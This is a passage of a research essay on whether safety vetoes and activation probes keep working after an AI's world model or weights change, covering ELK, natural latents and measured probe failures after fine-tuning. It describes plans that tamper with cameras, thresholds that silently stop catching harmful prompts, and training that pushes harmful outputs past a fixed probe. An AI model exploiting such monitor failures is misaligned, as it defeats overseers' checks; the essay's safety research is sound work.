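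Before modern chemistry, educated people might have described water as a clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and as one of the elements. Chemists then found that it was a compound. If "water" had meant "the element that fills lakes", their discovery would have shown that there was no water. On Kripke's and Putnam's view, people used the word for whatever stuff their samples were made of, so it applied to H₂O without anyone deciding to redefine it. Putnam also imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different composition. That liquid fits the everyday description of water, but on this view it isn't water because it isn't the same stuff as the samples.

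A description keeps the properties that people knew about and lets the underlying kind vary, while a pointer does the reverse. The right choice for a veto depends on the reason for the prohibition. A ban on releasing poisonous gas should cover any gas that poisons people, including gases discovered later, so a description works better. A ban on running over workers should still apply if the designers' description of workers turns out to be wrong in every respect, so a pointer works better. For extra caution, a veto could use both and block a plan if either matches.

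To rebind a pointer in the warehouse, the robot would play the old recordings through its new model and see which states the model infers. The recordings of people would produce moving patches of high occupancy, some stationary ones, and perhaps one on a ladder that a description based on walking pace would have missed. This works only if the new model can still read the recordings.

But "the cause" of a recording is ambiguous. The causes of a recording of a worker include the worker, an orange vest, the light reflected from it, the camera, and the manager who told the worker to walk down the aisle. Designers can rule out some of these with contrasting examples. If they add recordings of empty aisles from the same camera, the camera can't be what distinguishes the two sets. They can rule out the manager by including recordings of people who wandered in on their own. But they can only rule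 out the causes they think of, and the vest will remain a candidate if every worker wore one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of a very capable agent. The agent might then conclude that the simulation is the most probable cause of its camera images, and a pointer to that cause would refer to the simulation. This scenario seems remote from warehouses, but it shows that what a pointer refers to depends on all the agent's beliefs about where its data come from.

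### Concepts that any good model would contain

A search and a pointer both work only if the new model contains something to find. John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. People's values concern hidden variables in their own models of the world, and an AI's model may have no matching variables. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one of two worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that the pictures barely show. The person ranks the two about equally, even though they would much prefer the one without the genocide. Their preference is about what happens to the victims, whether or not they see it.

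If some concepts appear in every good model, designers could build their vetoes from those. Wentworth and Lorell state when this would be guaranteed. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observations, and Λ a hidden variable in the old model. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the two observations are independent once Λ is known, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
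- **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | *X*₁) = H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium is a good example of a natural latent. It is redundant because measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature. It also mediates between chunks that aren't too close together, because they have nothing else in common. Most pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂ and the observations are otherwise unrelated.

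Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, used earlier, says that any variable that mediates between two observations determines anything redundant between them. Their second theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, each using hidden variables that mediate between the two observations. The first agent can be certain that its hidden variable Λ is a function of the second agent's hidden variables, whatever those are, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. To prove the "only if" part, suppose the second agent uses *X*₁ itself as its hidden variable, which is allowed because *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂. Λ must then be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument, Λ must also be a function of *X*₂, so it is redundant between the two observations.

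The first theorem's guarantee requires a veto's trigger concept to be redundant, but not to mediate. "There is a person in aisle 4" is redundant across two cameras if each camera alone is enough to tell. It doesn't mediate between them, because their images also agree about the person's height and the colour of their jacket. The proof of "only if" uses only redundancy, so no weaker condition would give the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover a concept that only one sensor can detect, so the designers can test a trigger concept before any ontology shift by measuring how well each of two independent sensors detects it alone.

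The size of the errors matters more for vetoes than for Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records whether each batch has more heads or tails. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, and the theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. That is a good guarantee for something close to a fair yes-or-no question, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. But suppose someone is in aisle 4 only 1% of the time. That has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so a model with no information about people in the aisle would satisfy a guarantee of 0.12 bits. For rare events, which are the usual subject of vetoes, the sensors have to agree almost perfectly before the theorem gives a useful guarantee.

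### Whether good models do share concepts

The theorems describe what follows if natural latents exist. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that natural latents are common and that many different kinds of mind will come to use them. Wentworth and Lorell give some reasons to expect this. If a system has limited capacity and must predict some observations from others, it will tend to keep only the information those observations share. A system that must cope with faulty inputs will tend to rely on facts it can recover from several of them. They also note that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that the babies had already picked out most of the likely meanings.

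Critics reply that physics doesn't supply a single set of concepts. Even the standard example of one theory explaining another, the reduction of thermodynamics to the motion of molecules, requires a choice of which details to average over and an added assumption about the early universe. The limits that connect other theories, such as quantum and classical mechanics, are often singular, meaning that behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior just short of it. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale with their own concepts, and a mind that observed the world at a very different scale might never form ours.

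The critics accept that today's AI systems have a lot in common, but they attribute this to training on photographs and text that people made at the scale of everyday human life. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also chose what those instruments measure.

This argument seems stronger against the general hypothesis than against its use for vetoes. A warehouse robot has to predict the movements of objects about the size of people, and a model that ignored such objects would predict badly. The argument is stronger for an agent that works mostly at another scale. An agent that designs molecules might find a model that is excellent for its purpose but doesn't represent the patient who eventually takes the drug.

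Neural networks also provide direct evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers test this by giving the same items to two networks and comparing their internal representations. Some measures compare the overall geometry. Others compare neighbours. For each of 1,000 images, researchers find the ten other images that each network represents as most similar to it, then count how many appear in both sets. By chance, the two sets would share an average of only 0.1 images.

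Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that the two networks' representations are no longer matched item by item, and measuring the resulting scores. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, but the agreement about neighbours remains, even between networks trained on different kinds of data such as images and text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those items are.

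*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, but correcting that score can itself remove the geometric convergence. It therefore remains open whether networks converge in their overall geometry, and the agreement about neighbours is the safer finding.

For a veto, this favours labelling functions that depend on neighbours over ones that depend on distances, which don't carry over well. A rule that labels something a person if most of its nearest neighbours among the stored examples are people is more likely to carry over than one that requires its representation to lie within distance 3 of the average person. But the studies' measures of agreement average over all the items, so two networks could agree well overall and still disagree about the few people in wheelchairs.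 The studies also compare only networks that learned from human data, and none of them tests a change as large as the one from a list of objects to an occupancy map.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the new model contains the right concept, the designers still need a way to extract the answer from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses this problem. In its example, an AI predicts what cameras will show after a plan is carried out. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen whatever has really happened. The model may well represent the tampering, because it needs to do so to predict the images, but the images don't reveal it. ARC asks how to train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about the model's latent knowledge. It describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model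 of the world and a human's, and says this is closely related to ontology identification.

A veto's labelling function is a reporter that answers one question, such as "is there a person on the route?" *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains why the obvious way to train it, using cases that people have already labelled, may fail. The paper treats the AI's model and the human's as networks of variables linked by probabilities. The designers want a direct translator, which finds the AI's variable for the person and reports its value. They may instead get a human simulator, which predicts what the cameras will show and what a human would conclude from that. The two give the same answers whenever the human is right, and designers can only use cases in which they trust the human's labels.

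Suppose a plan in the warehouse parks a tall pallet in front of the only camera covering aisle 4, and the new model still predicts that someone will be standing behind it. A direct translator would report a person, and the veto would fire. A human simulator would report that the aisle looks empty, because a human watching the screen would think so. Both would have passed every test on the labelled recordings.

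The human simulator may also be easier to learn. If the AI's model is very large and foreign, translating from it could be much harder than simulating a person who looks at a screen. A simulator ignores most of the model's internal state, so designers might try to penalise simulators in training, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers depend heavily on that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible given the images. Its answers then depend on the internal state without reporting what the state means.

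Another suggestion is to have people interpret the model while it trains and record each concept as it forms, so that they never have to interpret an unfamiliar finished model all at once. This suits gradual shifts better than the sudden replacement of one model by another. A more common approach in practice is training a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, but a probe trained on human labels could also be a simulator.

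### The dispute over automated ontology identification

ARC looks for a method that would work without human help on each new model. Flint, in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, argues that such a method would have to do something suspiciously powerful. Flint considers questions that have a definite answer, yes or no, in every case in some set *C*. People can answer the cases in a smaller "easy set" *E* perfectly. The method must find a reporter that meets two requirements:

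- It is conservative, which means that it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- It is helpful, which means that it correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside *E*.

When asked "is the route clear?", a conservative reporter never says yes if someone is on the route, which is what a veto needs. It may also refuse a route that is clear. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a reporter could memorise the easy cases and refuse all others.

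Flint then repeats the process. The new "yes" cases are certain to be correct, so the designers can add them to the easy set, train another predictor, and find another reporter that goes further. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when the reporters answer everything in *C* correctly. A method that extends human concepts by a single case could therefore be repeated until they cover all of *C*.

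Flint finds this hard to believe, because people's values affect how they extend their concepts. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided the pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers had several reasonable ways to adjust their categories, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method that made such choices correctly would need to know those purposes, but its training data contained only factual answers. Flint hoped to prove from this that no such method exists, but did not find a proof.

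Several commenters objected to the repetition. One gave the example of a program that decides whether essays are about astrology. It improves by removing one blank space from the end of an essay and trying again. Each round settles some new cases, so every round counts as helpful, but even after infinitely many rounds the program has learned only to ignore blank spaces. Flint agreed that a round might have to settle a certain share of the remaining cases to count as helpful.

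Another objection was that no reporter is perfectly conservative. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct cases, 100 rounds have about a 37% chance of doing so. Flint suggested training several reporters with different sensors and accepting a "yes" only if all of them agree. This helps if they make mistakes independently. A critic replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, and adding more reporters would not catch a fault they all share.

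Some commenters objected that the repetition can't create information that the original data lacked. Two possible worlds could match on every easy case and differ on a harder one, and a perfectly safe reporter must then not answer "yes" to the harder one. Flint replied that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning, which works in practice. We don't find this convincing, because ordinary machine learning comes with no guarantee that it will never make a certain kind of mistake. Flint's better reply was that nobody knows how much information the easy cases contain. They might be enough to settle many of the harder ones, and the rounds might be the steps of a long calculation.

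The criticism most useful for vetoes is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. *C* was supposed to include only cases with a definite answer, and one critic argued that Flint's surprising conclusion came from later including cases where the question is unclear. Another proposed a reporter that answers the easy cases and some of the hard ones, and labels the rest "ambiguous". A planner could then look for plans that get a clear "yes". The warehouse robot doesn't need an answer for every situation if it can find a route that is definitely free of people.

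Flint replied that the reporter would have to know when to stop, which also depends on values. Suppose a plan turns a diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. The owner would hardly care. But if a surgical robot did the same to a dog, the dog would starve. Its organs would all look healthy, but its molecules would be mirror images of those in its food, so it couldn't digest anything. Geometry alone doesn't show that reflection is dangerous and rotation is safe, so a reporter trained on ordinary dogs might well report that the mirrored dog is healthy, just as it would for a dog that had moved across the room or turned around.

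One critic answered that any training data should have some set of safe extensions, such as the cases that follow from it logically, and that a reporter could stay within that set. This seems right, but the set may be small. Designers can enlarge it by telling the reporter which changes are harmless. For people in a warehouse, they could list quite a few, such as a change of clothes or position. But they would have to leave reflection off the list, and a designer who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to do so.

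## Measurements of fixed detectors after a neural network is updated

We know of no experiment that replaces an agent's ontology and then measures what its veto still blocks. The closest evidence comes from a routine problem with language models. Researchers train a probe to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a neural network's internal activations. Developers then train the network further without updating the probe. The probe acts as a labelling function, so its accuracy after the update gives some idea of how well a fixed veto might work after the agent's ontology changes.

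### Rotations and shifts

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, usually a few thousand of them. A linear probe takes the list *x* from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe fires if the score reaches a threshold. A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to train one, and running it costs very little compared with running the model.

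Suppose a network has just two activations. Harmful inputs sit at (1, 0), benign ones sit at (0, 0), and the probe fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. Further training could move the two groups in several ways:

| Change | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs | Probe fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | Harmful inputs |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| Shift of 0.6 to the left | (0.4, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | Nothing |
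| Shift of 0.6 to the right | (1.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | Everything |

The groups are exactly 1 apart in every row, so a newly trained probe would separate them perfectly, but the old probe is useless after any of the three changes. Smaller movements may do no harm. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the harmful inputs to about (0.87, 0.5), where the old probe still fires, and it keeps firing until the rotation reaches 60 degrees. Movement along the second coordinate alone never affects its output, because the probe gives that coordinate no weight.

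Most studies measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the example, the 90-degree rotation lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.5, because both groups now score the same. The shift to the left stops the probe from firing but leaves the AUC at 1, because harmful inputs still score higher than benign ones. AUC can't reveal this kind of failure because it ignores the threshold, and a veto depends on whether the score crosses that threshold.

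### Fine-tuning damages more probes than compression does

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. The last, QLoRA, applied LoRA to a quantized model. The fine-tuning data taught general instruction-following, safe refusals or the removal of personal information. Duan trained each probe at six layers and on five subsets of the examples, which gave 2,520 usable comparisons.

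Quantization lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases, and never below 0.70, Duan's threshold for considering a probe unusable. LoRA lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and QLoRA in 54%, and each made about 14% of the probes unusable.

The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect:

| Probe detects | Median AUC before update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Unusable afterwards |
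|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages include the quantized models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization accounts for only 16 of the 768 large falls in the whole study, so fine-tuning must have caused at least 344 of the 360 large falls among the personal-information probes. That is more than four in five of the 420 fine-tuned cases.

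Duan suggests that probes for personal information break easily because the concept is narrow. The examples differed from ordinary text only in containing specific details, and fine-tuning may easily displace such a small feature. Some of the updates also directly retrained how the model handles personal information. But training on refusals hardly affected the probe for unsafe requests, so updating a model on a probe's subject doesn't necessarily break the probe. If vetoes behave similarly, a broad trigger concept such as "person" might survive an update better than a narrow one such as "person carrying something fragile".

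The updated models usually still contained the information. Duan trained new probes on them in 42 of the cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Retraining needs labelled examples. For a repair without labels, Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This is a translation map like de Blanc's φ, but it is fitted to pairs of activations for the same input instead of being derived from the structure of the two models.

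In a test of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and this realignment repaired the other 111. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but typical results were much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each input with itself.

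### The threshold can fail when the ranking doesn't

Duan judged probes mainly by AUC, which would miss a pure shift. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for shifts directly. They set each probe's threshold so that the probe fired on 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later public version of the model. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second set of prompts, making 18 cases.

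In nine cases, the update started from a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and both versions received the prompt as plain text. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of these cases. In the other nine, most of which started from a model that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in false alarms.

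False alarms rose most when Mistral-7B v0.1 was instruction-tuned, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79.1% of the harmful prompts, up from 39.6%. A veto that changed like this would block many plans needlessly, but it would still protect people.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This is probably the result in this section most like a lapsed veto, because the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before but missed most of the harmful ones. The update also changed how the model handles positions in a text, and Shire and Kim didn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

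A simple calculation gives nearly the same figures. Suppose scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores on harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of benign prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts, but the AUC stays at 0.98. If an update instead raises every score by 1.3, false alarms rise to 15% of benign prompts.

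Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim could account for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases when they allowed for changes in both the mean and the spread of the benign scores, and in 73.0% when they allowed only for a change in the mean.

The type of training mattered too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions in one run and on safety data in another. The threshold's error was about five and a half times as large after the safety training. In both runs, the error was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400. They did each run only once, so chance may have played a part, but a short update isn't necessarily safe. The result also qualifies Duan's finding about refusals, because safety training can apparently change a probe's scores a lot without harming its ranking.

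Resetting the threshold takes little effort. Designers keep 1,000 benign prompts, run them through the new model, and choose a threshold that 1% of them reach. In the nine cases that started from a base model, this brought false alarms back to within 2% of the target rate. But a reset doesn't necessarily restore detection: afterward, the probe for the instruction-trained Mistral detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

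Realignment solved less of this problem than Duan's results suggest. It preserved the AUC, but one way of fitting the map left the false-alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A map limited to rotations and reflections left it that far off in 13 of the 27. Designers who realign a veto would still need to measure how often it fires and adjust the threshold.

Stored benign cases also help detect a failure. A probe set to fire on 1% of benign prompts would fire on about 50 of 5,000. After the Mistral update that made it more permissive, the probe would have fired on about three. Operators of a warehouse robot could run the same check on recordings of empty aisles as soon as they install a new model, instead of waiting months for an unusual gap in the veto's log.

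This check can miss a rotation, though. In the two-dimensional example, a 90-degree rotation leaves the benign inputs at (0, 0), so their scores don't change, but the harmful inputs stop setting off the probe. Designers therefore also need stored examples of the forbidden outcome.

### Why some probes survive large changes

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that probes survived much better than Duan found. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made each distilled model by training the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger model R1.

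The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the development prompts and 0.053 on a separate set, where most changes were gains. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

One reason is that a 30-degree rotation doesn't reduce the separation between the two groups very much. If it were the only change, and the groups formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. The probes kept more than their own rotations alone would leave, between 88% and 98% on the distilled models. According to Tsatsos, this is because some of the rotation was in directions that have zero weight in the probe, like the second coordinate in our example.

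The threshold again did worse than the ranking. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos also found that changing the prompts could matter more than changing the model. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the development set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set, even on the original models.

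Tsatsos and Duan disagree less than their headline results suggest. Duan's most stable probe was trained on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos also used. Tsatsos also chose the layer where the groups were easiest to separate, while Duan's figures combine six layers of varying quality. But these differences don't explain the whole disagreement. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred refusals. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes for XSTest then lost between 0.051 and 0.097 of their AUC on average across layers.

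Results from other kinds of training are just as mixed. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's benchmark performance during pretraining. A probe trained on the model at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the finished model, but another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming tasks lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A newly trained probe scored 0.792, which recovered about half of the loss, far less than the 98.1% in Duan's study.

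Training can also make a concept easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, for each OLMo-3 model, new probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors after instruction training than before. The result may depend on where in the text the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about a text's authorship and found that later training left the activations at the words of the text almost unchanged but reorganised those at the point where the model forms its answer. At that point, even probes trained on the new version did worse on at least one collection of texts in four of six model families.

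### When the information itself is lost

The repairs so far depend on the new model still distinguishing the forbidden cases from the permitted ones. In experiments on small networks, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found one situation where the model still made this distinction and another where it didn't.

When Dingeto simply continued training, the probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. The information was still intact, since an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Dingeto fitted the map on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations. In three cases analyzed more closely, rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions. Two of those three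 cases compared networks trained separately from the start, so the exact proportions may not apply to ordinary updates.

The information did disappear under a different training objective. One model described the network's activations in words, and another approximately rebuilt them from that description. Dingeto then trained the network to make its activations more like the rebuilt ones. Details that the descriptions left out disappeared from the network. New probes also failed, so realignment was not possible. The network still predicted text as well as before.

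As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the network to keep chosen information readable. During training, additional linear classifiers predict that information from the activations, and their errors count towards the network's overall loss. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes then detected which of the words had recently appeared with an AUC of about 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary version of the model. Any drop in prediction accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

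When Dingeto removed the extra classifiers and continued training, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps and to about 0.8 by step 2,000, even though Dingeto trained new probes each time. Using the extra classifiers at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. To keep a world model's representation of people readable, designers would therefore have to include this objective in every later update.

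They would also need labels for the trigger concept while the new model was learning, so they must already know which of its training cases are examples of that concept. A readable concept may also have little influence on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations that contained the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed. If the same were true in the warehouse, a veto might read a "person" label that had little effect on the model's predictions about where people would be.

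### Describing inputs by their similarity to fixed examples

Bakker and Louizos use relative representations, which describe an input by how similar it is to each of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They run 300 or 600 anchors through a model, then measure the angle between a new input's activations and those of each anchor. They train a probe on this list of angles. To use the probe on a second model, they run the same anchors through that model and measure the angles again. The list has the same length for both models, even if one has more layers or more activations per layer.

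A rotation doesn't affect such a probe, because it leaves every angle the same, but a shift can. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart when measured from the origin, but about 121 degrees apart after both move 0.6 to the left. Bakker and Louizos combine the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match the layers of one model to those of another.

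They tested these probes on separately trained models, a much larger change than fine-tuning. In each of four groups of tasks, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the AUC above chance. On unsafe completions from one dataset, for example, a probe trained on the target model itself had an AUC of 0.949, while one transferred from another model had 0.864. On mathematics problems, where the probe predicts early on whether the model's solution will be correct, transferred probes reached 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes trained directly on each model.

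Transfer sometimes failed even though the concept was present. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probes had an AUC of about 0.52, close to guessing, but a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. Unlike the other models in that test, GPT-OSS-20B routes each input through only some of its parts, but Bakker and Louizos couldn't tell whether this caused the failure. Transferred probes for unsafe completions were also weak on some newer models, with AUCs as low as 0.575.

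Bakker and Louizos found that their probes held up better than standard ones after two ordinary kinds of update, quantization and fine-tuning. But when probes were moved between models, the fraction of cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate fell more than the AUC did, so designers would still have to check the threshold.

If the warehouse robot's grid model and new occupancy model both accept the same recordings as input, the robot could run the 300 recordings of people, pallets and empty aisles through both without labelling anything in the new model. But if the occupancy model produced nearly the same state for a standing worker and a shelf, the angles would be nearly the same too, and the veto could not distinguish the worker from the shelf.

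### How close the analogy is

Most of these updates are milder than an ontology shift. Fine-tuning usually moves a concept to a slightly different place in the activations, whereas the warehouse robot's new model has no object types at all. Transfer between separately trained language models is closer to an ontology shift, but those models all learned from human writing and process the same kind of input. We expect a fixed veto to do worse after an ontology shift than probes did after fine-tuning, but we can't estimate how much worse from these experiments.

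These measurements confirm that a detector can fail without an error message. A probe with 4,096 weights will return a score for any list of 4,096 numbers, whatever those numbers represent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same size, so Bakker and Louizos could apply an ordinary probe for one model directly to the other. The probe ran normally but performed at chance. The warehouse veto fails in a similar way when it still checks for object type 4 after that number has come to mean pallet trucks.

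The probes were outside the network, and in most of these studies training did not reward the network for avoiding detection. A veto inside an agent is under more pressure, because the planner searches for plans that the veto permits. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that when training penalised whatever a fixed probe detected, harmful outputs moved across the probe's boundary until it flagged none of them, although a new probe could still have separated them from harmless ones. The probes in these studies mostly classified text already in the model's context, whereas a veto has to classify predicted outcomes, so it can also fail because the prediction is wrong.

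The tests are small for judging a safeguard against rare disasters. Duan tested each probe on at most about 300 examples, half of them positive. Even if a repaired probe caught all 150 positive examples, its true miss rate could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. A 2% miss rate would be good for a filter on chatbot requests, but it could mean that a robot moving pallets fails to detect one person in fifty.

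## Learned prohibitions and whether they move to new concepts

An agent can also learn a prohibition through training, without a written rule or labelling function. Training connects the prohibition to whatever concepts the agent already uses, much as a child learns to avoid a hot stove without a definition of "stove". If training continues while the world model changes, it might keep that connection up to date. The most detailed argument for this is about goals rather than prohibitions. It comes from shard theory, an account by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner of how people and trained AI systems come to have values.

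### How reward could hold a concept in place

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it earned reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, and whose brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* applies this to neural networks, where a computation that earns reward becomes more likely to run again on similar inputs. When several shards are active, each can raise or lower the chance that a plan is chosen.

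In these terms, a learned prohibition is a shard that bids against plans with a certain outcome. It resembles a penalty more than a written veto, because its bid has limited strength and other shards can outbid it. It works as a veto only if the other shards are never strong enough to outbid it.

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical way of training an AI to value diamonds. Turner made up the details and doesn't think this is the most likely route to advanced AI. The AI first learns to predict a large body of data, which gives it a concept of diamonds if diamond is a natural abstraction. It then learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Next, the designers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object. Few of the AI's concepts apart from "diamond" separate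 the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so the AI should learn something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". The designers then train it on mazes, chess games and other hard tasks, each with a diamond at the end.

Meanwhile, the AI keeps learning to predict, and its world model gains more advanced concepts. Turner argues that these won't displace "diamond", because using that concept leads the AI to the reward, and each reward strengthens its use. The old concept "gradient starves" competing concepts, leaving little training signal to strengthen their use.

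We can illustrate this with a simple learning rule. Suppose the AI's eagerness to approach an object is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ is 1 if the old concept applies to the object and *x*₂ is 1 if a newer concept does. Each reward moves the weights so that the total gets closer to 1. If both concepts apply to every diamond and both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. But if *w*₁ has already reached 0.95 when the new concept appears, the AI has only 0.05 left to learn. The two concepts share it equally, and the weights end at 0.975 and 0.025.

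One commenter doubted that training favours existing shards in this way, since each update strengthens every input that would have helped, and suspected that the order of learning matters less in very large networks. The first point holds in the example, where each reward raises both weights by the same amount and the old concept stays ahead only because its weight was larger to begin with. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, would gradually remove that lead.

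A smaller head start would help in an ontology shift, because keeping rival concepts from getting credit protects a value only while the old concept exists. If the new world model stops computing the old concept, *x*₁ is always 0 and the AI's eagerness falls from 1 to 0.025. If the two concepts had shared the credit, it would have fallen only to about 0.5.

Reward may also help preserve the old concept, because it trains the network to keep computing whatever the value uses. Dingeto's experiment gives some indirect support for this, because the chosen words became harder to read from the network soon after training stopped rewarding their readability. If the concept disappears anyway, new rewards can retrain the value. For example, if each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the new concept's weight rises from 0.025 to above 0.5 after seven rewards.

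### Prohibitions get little practice

Turner's argument is about a value that earns reward all the time. We extend it to prohibitions, where it looks much weaker because an agent that obeys a prohibition rarely receives the penalty that trained it to obey.

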